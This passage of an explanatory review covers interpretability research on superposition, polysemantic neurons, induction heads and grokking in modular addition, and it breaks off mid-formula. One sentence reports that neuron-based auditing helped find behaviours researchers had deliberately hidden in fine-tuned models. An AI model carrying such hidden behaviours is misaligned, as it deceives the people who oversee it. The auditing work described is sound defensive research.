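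The one-layer transformers of 2023 had shown a similar pattern. When researchers compared the Arabic feature's effects on next-token scores in the two transformers, the effects on Arabic tokens agreed and most of the others looked like noise. This was only a resemblance, however, and Olah and colleagues asked readers to treat their note like preliminary results from a colleague at a lab meeting. They also built a more complex toy network in which real and interference weights were similar in size, so ignoring the small weights would not remove the interference.

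Stronger evidence required finding specific interference weights in a trained language model. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer of 2.9 million parameters trained on English text and computer code. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It has no normalisation steps, so they could calculate its virtual weights exactly. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP layer's output from its input. They carried the transcoder's errors along separately, so the expanded model still gave the same predictions.

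The expanded model has about 331 million virtual weights. The direct path from input to output accounts for 21 million of these, because it connects 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions to 4,096 possible next tokens. Only about 2.1 million trained numbers in the original transformer determine all of these weights, so training can't set each one independently, and some will take values that don't help the model.

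In one case, the model had to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The last token it had seen was "IN", and the right answer was "E". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" raised the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of virtual weights. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w on the direct path from a token to a possible next token, it is approximately

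½ w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is 1 when the first token is present and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the model gives to the next token. Even a large weight has little effect if p is always close to zero when the first token is present. This is the case for "utions", because other paths through the network strongly lower its score after "IN". Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted these weights by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

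A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when researchers remove it. If the loss falls, the weight was harmful. "utions" is never the right answer after "IN", so whenever "IN" is present, removing the weight w that connects them changes the loss by log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ʷ)), where p is the probability the model gives "utions" before the removal. This change is negative for any positive w, so the model would do slightly better without the weight every time.

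This example is good evidence for superposition because it doesn't depend on dictionary learning. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so the result can't be due to a badly chosen feature. If the model could have set this weight separately, nothing in training would have pushed it to be large. But the example is only evidence about the residual stream, and doesn't help explain why MLP neurons might be polysemantic.

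Large virtual weights are sometimes informative. One transcoder feature responded to Chinese text, and its largest weights correctly raised the scores of tokens used to write Chinese characters. Another responded mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, yet its largest weights were for Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list but left some harmful weights among the helpful ones near the top.

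### What was left after pruning

If interference were the only thing making the virtual weights hard to read, removing it should leave a small set that people could study directly. Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective. The full model had a loss of 3.38 nats. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. When they kept just 1%, about as many weights as the original transformer has parameters, the model became much worse.

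They also measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. About 48% were helpful on average and 13% had no effect. Even counting only the weights whose helpfulness was statistically significant, the share was still tens of percent, which means tens of millions of weights in a one-layer model.

Turner and colleagues estimate that a less strict standard, preserving 90% of the total helpfulness, would require only 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million. That is still nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model, and the estimate doesn't account for how the weights might interact when many are removed together. The researchers think their choice of units is the main problem. For example, if the model handles tokens partly by language or part of speech, a few weights between those categories might replace thousands between individual tokens.

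These measurements would be hard to repeat on a large model. Even in this small one, calculating helpfulness for every weight would have taken too much computation. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had many virtual weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suggested that these were interference weights but had no further evidence.

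### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Bricken and colleagues originally hoped to train models without superposition. They trained some in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons still weren't easy to interpret.

They explain why with an example. Suppose a text contains four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token, and a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but can do no better in the other contexts than give each of the three remaining tokens a probability of ⅓. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model gives the correct token a probability of ½ in every context, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even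 though no features overlap.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons that had made the idea popular. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped introduce the idea. The early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network rather than a transformer, in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

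Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its design, while keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the new version 99–100% were. This is a strong argument against superposition as the cause of polysemanticity in that layer. If the neurons had been polysemantic because there were too few of them, they should have stayed polysemantic in a network of the same size. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

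Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and expands to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If you saw the neuron only after training, its first and last meanings would look unrelated.

### How many neurons are readable?

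Cammarata reports preliminary audits of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

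Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also makes neurons look more specialized than counting whole neurons would. In the toy networks, two unrelated features often shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. A neuron that did this would count as two poles with one feature each.

These figures seem to contradict the median score of 0 that Bricken and colleagues gave to neurons in 2023, but the two studies looked at very different models and judged them differently. Bricken and colleagues sampled evenly across the range of activation strengths, while Cammarata gives more attention to strong activations, so part of the disagreement is about whether weak activations matter.

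*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%, so most of what these neurons contribute comes from their strongest activations.

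They then traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into modes, or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered much more than the others. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested each description by using it to predict the neuron's behaviour. Given the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, but the passages it had to rule out were random text, which is easier to reject than closely related text. In a harder test, activations predicted from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

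A reply published soon after, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The 92.2% figure also leaves out one expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, the model Tigges and colleagues tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%.

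The reply also found that, in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. It has not yet repeated this check on the Goodfire model or tested Cammarata's 90% figure. Its results measure how many neurons a model uses, not whether people can understand each one. But an explanation of a single token that involves 286,000 neurons would be hard to follow even if every neuron had a clear description.

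In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe circuits as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they used the neurons directly to trace circuits for particular tasks. Researchers may therefore not always need a sparse autoencoder to study the MLP layers, whether or not superposition occurs there.

### Different answers for different parts of a model

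A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still have a consistent effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model name both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic if you consider only the prompts that activate it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts usually depend on many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts, so information can be distributed across neurons and still be readable.

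All of this is compatible with superposition in the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that are using most of their capacity. Her reasons include the residual stream's greater need for compression and the excessive interference that superposition everywhere would cause. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than neurons.

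This division fits the evidence fairly well. The harmful weight from "IN" to "utions" and the millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet both concern the residual stream, while the studies by Cammarata, Tigges and their colleagues concern neurons. The evidence about neurons is newer and less settled. It gives good reason to doubt that superposition explains most polysemantic neurons in large models, but it doesn't rule out that superposition affects some of them.

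Readable neurons would let researchers search a model for signs of harmful behaviour without training a dictionary first. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tried this on open-weight models. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models.

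## What did language models of one and two layers reveal about larger ones?

About two years before Bricken and colleagues turned to dictionary learning, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found a way to interpret some language models directly from their weights. The models they studied in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* had zero, one or two layers, with attention heads but no MLPs. They explained most of what the one-layer models did, and in the two-layer models they found a circuit, the induction head, that also appears in much larger models.

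### The output as a sum of paths

The simplest of these models has no layers at all. It looks up the embedding of the current token and converts it straight into logits. If t is the token, W_E is the matrix of embeddings and W_U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, then

logits = W_U W_E t

This model predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it can at most learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

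An attention layer adds the outputs of its heads to the stream. Since the stream is a sum, the logits at position i are a sum too:

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U W_O W_V W_E) tⱼ

Here Aʰᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that head h gives to position j when it is working at position i. W_V and W_O belong to head h. W_V computes the value, and W_O writes it into the stream. The first term is the direct path from the current token to the output, and each head contributes one more path. The models typically had 12 heads per layer, so a one-layer model has 13 paths, and researchers can study each one separately. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that mostly rescales the numbers.)

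Multiplying out a head's matrices gives two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

- The query-key (QK) circuit, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, gives the attention score for each pair of tokens, which determines how strongly the current token attends to an earlier one.
- The output-value (OV) circuit, W_U W_O W_V W_E, gives the effect of an attended token on the logit of every possible next token.

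### Skip-trigrams

In a one-layer model, each head's effect involves an earlier token, the current token and the next token. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head can raise the score of "mind". Elhage and colleagues call these patterns skip-trigrams. Apart from a few heads that attend mainly by position, a one-layer attention-only model consists of skip-trigrams and the direct path.

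Most of the skip-trigrams are a crude form of copying. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads attended to tokens that could plausibly come next and mainly raised the scores of those tokens. Some copying heads also deal with quirks of the vocabulary. The name "Ralph" is usually one token, but it splits into "R" and "alph" when there is no space before it. A head can then attend from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph".

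The two tables also explain a strange kind of mistake. Suppose one head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the scores of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit's output doesn't depend on the current token, so the head must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights. These errors would have been hard to explain from the model's output alone.

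### How an induction head works

With two layers, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first layer wrote. Suppose the text so far is A B C A. The earlier A was followed by B, so B is a good guess for the next token. The model can make this guess in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The stream at position 2 now records both that the token there is B and that the token before it was A.
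2. In the second layer, the induction head works at position 4. Its query comes from the current token, A. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so they represent A at position 2, B at position 3 and C at position 4. The query matches the key at position 2.
3. The induction head's value at position 2 comes from the token there, B. The head copies this to position 4 and raises the logit of B.

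One layer isn't enough because the attention score between positions 4 and 2 would depend only on the tokens A and B and their positions, so it would be the same whatever token came before B. Attending to the first A instead wouldn't help, because attention only moves information forwards, so nothing at position 1 can depend on the B that comes later. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the same reason for needing two layers, and studies the circuit in a model with one head per layer.

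This rule works for any A and B, so it should work even on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English is useless, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights and found that all the induction heads had a QK circuit that matched identical tokens and an OV circuit that copied.

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, ran a stricter test, which Adam Scherlis described in a comment published with Anthropic's follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The Redwood researchers replaced the two heads' attention patterns with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's contribution to the loss remained. An exact previous-token pattern preserved 99% of the first head's contribution. For the induction head, a simple pattern based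 on matching one token preserved about 65%, and also matching pairs of tokens added another 10%. The three steps above therefore explain most of the two heads' contribution, but not all of it. Elhage and colleagues later fixed a software bug in one of their diagrams, and the corrected diagram showed that two of their induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens.

A two-layer circuit can do more than copy from the most recent match. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that by spreading its attention over several imperfect matches, the circuit can approximate the smoothing methods that older language models used to combine evidence from longer and shorter stretches of context.

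### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including versions that match similar tokens rather than identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its prompt. They measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. The difference is larger when a model benefits more from the extra context.

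"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers. Most were small models of one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and six were larger models with between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. The paper classed a head as an induction head if, on a repeated random sequence, it attended to the token that had followed the previous copy of the current token and raised the attended token's logit.

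In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, so the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the loss curve. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which the text repeats, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed the previous two uses of "Mrs".

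Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues also changed when induction heads could form. In some models they let each head mix the key at position j with the key before it:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns σ(α), a number between 0 and 1, during training. This change does the previous-token head's job, so one layer should be enough for in-context learning. One-layer models did develop it, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. Barez and colleagues consider such experiments valuable because removing a head from a trained model shows only that the model depends on it then, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

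The ablations were still the strongest evidence. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 of them, each removing one attention head, and found that almost all the in-context learning in the small attention-only models came from induction heads.

### Why the evidence was weaker for large models

They rated their own evidence for two claims, and it became weaker as the models became larger and more realistic:

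| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The six larger models were not ablated, because a bigger model has more attention heads to remove and each removal takes longer to test. These models also had only about 15 saved checkpoints each, compared with 200 for the small ones, so it was harder to tell whether two changes happened together.

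MLP layers caused a deeper problem, because several techniques that had worked on the small models depended on not having any. The first was splitting the output into paths. Once the attention pattern is known, an attention layer only multiplies and adds, so its matrices can be multiplied out. An MLP layer also applies a non-linear function to each neuron, and the calculation no longer separates into independent paths from tokens to logits. Elhage and colleagues could still calculate how tokens affect the neurons of the first MLP layer, and how the neurons of the last one affect the logits. But this helps only if the neurons themselves make sense, and they'd had little success with those. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. (Turner and colleagues later got round the problem in a one-layer model by replacing the neurons with transcoder features.)

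In larger models, researchers also could no longer confirm an induction head from its weights, so Olsson and colleagues relied on a behavioural test. Heads can pass that test in more than one way, and the researchers saw signs of a different method in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One head finds an earlier copy of the current token and fetches its position, and a second head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. The researchers' own models couldn't do this because they didn't store positions in the residual stream.

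Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. In an attention-only model, in-context learning is essentially a sum of contributions from the heads. With MLPs, it can also come from interactions between heads and neurons, so the damage from removing a head doesn't show how much the head contributes on its own. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that removing the top induction head from the released model Pythia-70M lowered a score for in-context copying by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

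For larger models, Olsson and colleagues relied partly on examples. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the test for induction also helped translate between English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. These examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning they account for. Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling alternative was that other circuits linking heads in different layers might form at the same time as induction heads and account for more of that learning.

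### Copying and few-shot learning

Later research has confirmed that larger models have induction heads and use them for copying. *Reading Without a Reader* found strong ones in all eight small open models it tested. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences, though a 3-billion-parameter model did somewhat better than chance. These heads also seem to form because models need to copy. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in copying component learned only 4 induction heads, while ordinary models learned 13 to 15.

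The larger claim, that induction heads do most in-context learning, has held up less well. Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task. Adding the average output of these function vector heads to a model's activations often lets the model do the task even when the answers in its prompt have been shuffled.

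They tested 12 released models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Some heads score fairly high on both measures, so the researchers kept the strongest function vector heads in place when they removed induction heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, this hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so researchers who studied only small models could easily have missed the difference.

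The result was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three further models. Olsson and colleagues had acknowledged that their measure differed from few-shot learning and didn't isolate particular abilities, but they expected the two to go together on average. That assumption seems to have been the main mistake for large models.

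There may also be more than one kind of induction. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words and matter for translating them, alongside the original kind, which copies token by token. When Feucht, Todd and colleagues removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. These findings fit the translation head in Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model, which was very good at finding the matching place but scored only 0.20 for copying.

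### Training with less copying

Induction heads could still matter as a stage in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared in the Pythia models after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, and the reverse never happened. They suggested that the simpler mechanism, induction, might help models learn the more complex one.

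Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training two 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same text. They trained one normally. For the other, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted (31.7% of tokens), so learning to copy did not directly lower the training loss. At the end of training, this model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

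The sudden change in the loss curve disappeared, but the modified model was still capable of few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that require new answers, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of the ordinary model's score came from copying, because the correct answer often appeared among the examples in tasks with few possible answers. When the researchers removed those cases, the modified model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Both models also acquired few-shot learning at about the same time.

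This is good evidence that few-shot learning doesn't depend on the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues observed. It doesn't show that a model needs no induction heads, because the modified model still had some, though fewer and weaker ones. The main comparison also used only one training run of each kind.

The abruptness may be less significant than it looks. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the window around the jump.

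### Learning that comes later

In small models, the measured amount of in-context learning stayed almost constant after the jump, but larger models keep changing how they use their prompts for much longer. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave models invented words whose endings the prompt defines. In one prompt, "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The prompt includes the example "big one zud = zud-or-um" and asks for the form of "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending from the closest example will output "wug-or-um".

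Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model not to attend to the misleading ending through the ten heads that most favoured copying it, the model still never produced the correct form, so copying wasn't simply blocking an ability the model already had.

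They also followed OLMo-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, through its training. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the word "many" began to influence its answer more than the misleading example did. Its accuracy at choosing among four possible answers rose above chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could write the correct form unaided only at about 3.6 trillion. Anthropic's small models had trained on about 10 billion tokens.

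## How does a small transformer learn modular addition, and why does it generalise late?

Induction heads form abruptly enough to leave a bump in a language model's loss curve. Small transformers trained on arithmetic can change even more abruptly, long after they seem to have finished learning. Researchers have worked out in detail the procedure that one of these networks learned and how that procedure developed during training.

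### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers to complete tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Every number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network was shown some of a table's entries and had to infer the rest, as in a Sudoku.

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the division table. Within 1,000 steps it got almost all of the training examples right. On the other half, it did barely better than guessing for the first 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to become almost perfect. They called this "grokking", and the word now means generalising to unseen examples long after memorising the training examples. Normally, if a network does perfectly on its training data and badly on everything else, its developers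 conclude that it has overfitted and stop training.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. On a task about combining permutations, when the network was trained on only 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay, a training penalty that favours solutions with small weights, helped the networks generalise most. It more than halved the number of examples they needed compared with most other methods. But weight decay can't fully explain grokking, because the best-known run didn't use any.

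Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found that the weights reflected the circular structure of the problem. They didn't work out how the network used this structure.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda and Lieberum published a first answer in August 2022, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the full account in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It has a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, with fewer than 230,000 parameters in total. The input is "a b =", and the network gives its answer at the equals sign.

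There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, with a weight decay of 1. The network soon memorised the training pairs but generalised to the rest only at around epoch 10,000. A rerun of this set-up, *Grokking on modular addition*, took about 21 minutes on one graphics processor.

The procedure the model learned can be pictured with the numbers 0 to 112 placed around a circle. At frequency k, each step of 1 is k/113 of a full turn, so the number a is at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. Adding 113 makes k full turns and returns to the same angle, so the sum wraps around as it does in modular addition.

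The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, it does the following:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa), cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb). These are the coordinates of the two numbers on the circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them to get the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   - cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
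   - sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights calculate cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b)) cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b)) sin(wₖc).

The logit for c is a weighted sum of the five cosines from step 3. The network doesn't have to multiply any more variables together in this last step, because cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) are fixed for each c and it can store them in its weights.

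For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 is at 70° and 80 is at 328°. These angles add up to 398°, which is 38° past a full turn, the same angle as 17. When c = 17, a + b − c is 113, which corresponds to a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all five cosines equal 1.

One frequency wouldn't be enough. At frequency 14, eight steps come to 112/113 of a turn, so 25 is at almost the same angle as 17 and its cosine is 0.998. But at frequency 35, 25 is almost exactly opposite 17. The table shows the cosines for the right answer and three wrong ones:

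| Frequency | 17 (correct) | 18 | 25 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Sum | 5 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

With equal weights, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1. Both are 16 away from the right answer and score about 2.6. The real network also scales the cosines up, so the differences between logits are much larger than in the table. Its loss on unseen pairs is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so it gives the wrong answers a combined probability of about 1 in 4 million on average.

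Step 2 is the hardest for a transformer because it requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this, since a head multiplies its attention weights by its values. In this network, each head's attention to a is close to ½ plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b, and almost all the rest goes to b. The values contain waves too, so the head's output contains products such as cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb). Two of the heads work this way. The other two seem mainly to make the embeddings larger, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that this compensates for weight decay keeping the embedding weights small.

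### Evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues began by applying a Fourier transform to the embeddings, rewriting them as sums of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significant, and later parts of the network used only five of those. The attention patterns, neuron activations and logits were periodic as well. This suggests that the network works with circles, but it doesn't show how the network uses them.

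The output weights provided more direct evidence. The researchers multiplied together the matrices from the neurons to the logits and found that ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, accounted for nearly all of the product, leaving a remainder less than 0.55% of its size. Along these directions, the neurons' activations closely matched cos(wₖ(a + b)) and sin(wₖ(a + b)), as step 2 requires, with 93–98% of the variance explained. A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

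For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using only sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, explained more than 85% of the variance in activation. The neurons assigned to a frequency also affected the logits almost entirely through that frequency.

Finally, they used ablations to test whether the network depends on the parts they had identified:

| Change to the network | Effect on loss |
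|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | Rises by 3% |
| Remove every frequency except the five from the logits | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | Falls by 50% |
| Remove the ten directions | Rises to 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network is worse than guessing. The two falls in loss are the most convincing results, because keeping only the parts the explanation describes should have raised the loss if the explanation had left out something important. The evidence is weaker for the 79 neurons that didn't fit a formula as well.

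Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks. All the other transformers in the study that were trained with weight decay and generalised also used this algorithm, but later research found that networks can also learn to add in other ways.

### What happens before the jump

Knowing the final algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for early signs of it in saved copies of the network. They wanted a progress measure, a quantity that changes smoothly before an abrupt change in behaviour and is causally linked to it. Barak and colleagues had introduced the idea in 2022 for a different task. Nanda and colleagues defined two such measures:

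- **Restricted loss** is the network's loss when they keep only the five key frequencies in its logits. It is low if the trigonometric algorithm already works by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data when they remove those five frequencies and keep everything else. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so they mostly survive. Excluded loss is therefore low if the network still relies on memory and high if it relies on the algorithm.

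The two measures split training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gradually shifts from memorising answers to using the algorithm, while its training and test losses barely change. The test loss stays high because the memorised solution is still there and disrupts the answers to unseen pairs. Restricting the network to the key frequencies at this stage made it more accurate, so it could already partly solve the problem while its test loss was high. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution, and the test loss drops.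 The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly while the circuit forms and sharply during cleanup, which also suggests that weight decay drives the cleanup.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, repeated the measurements on 29 transformers trained to add modulo 97. They dated grokking to when a network reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs. On average, restricted loss had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before this point, and excluded loss had risen halfway about 1,000 steps before it, so the order holds across many runs. But 3,000 steps before the 95% mark, the networks were already about 16% accurate, compared with about 1% for guessing, so ordinary test results also showed some of the progress.

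### Why memorisation gives way

The three phases describe the delay but don't fully explain it. Nanda and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made their networks generalise sooner, and that the networks never generalised without weight decay or some other regularisation (a constraint that discourages overfitting). The delay also depended on the amount of training data. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised immediately, and those trained on 20% or less didn't generalise within 40,000 epochs.

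Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that two circuits compete. With weight decay, training minimises

prediction loss + λ × ½ × (sum of squared weights)

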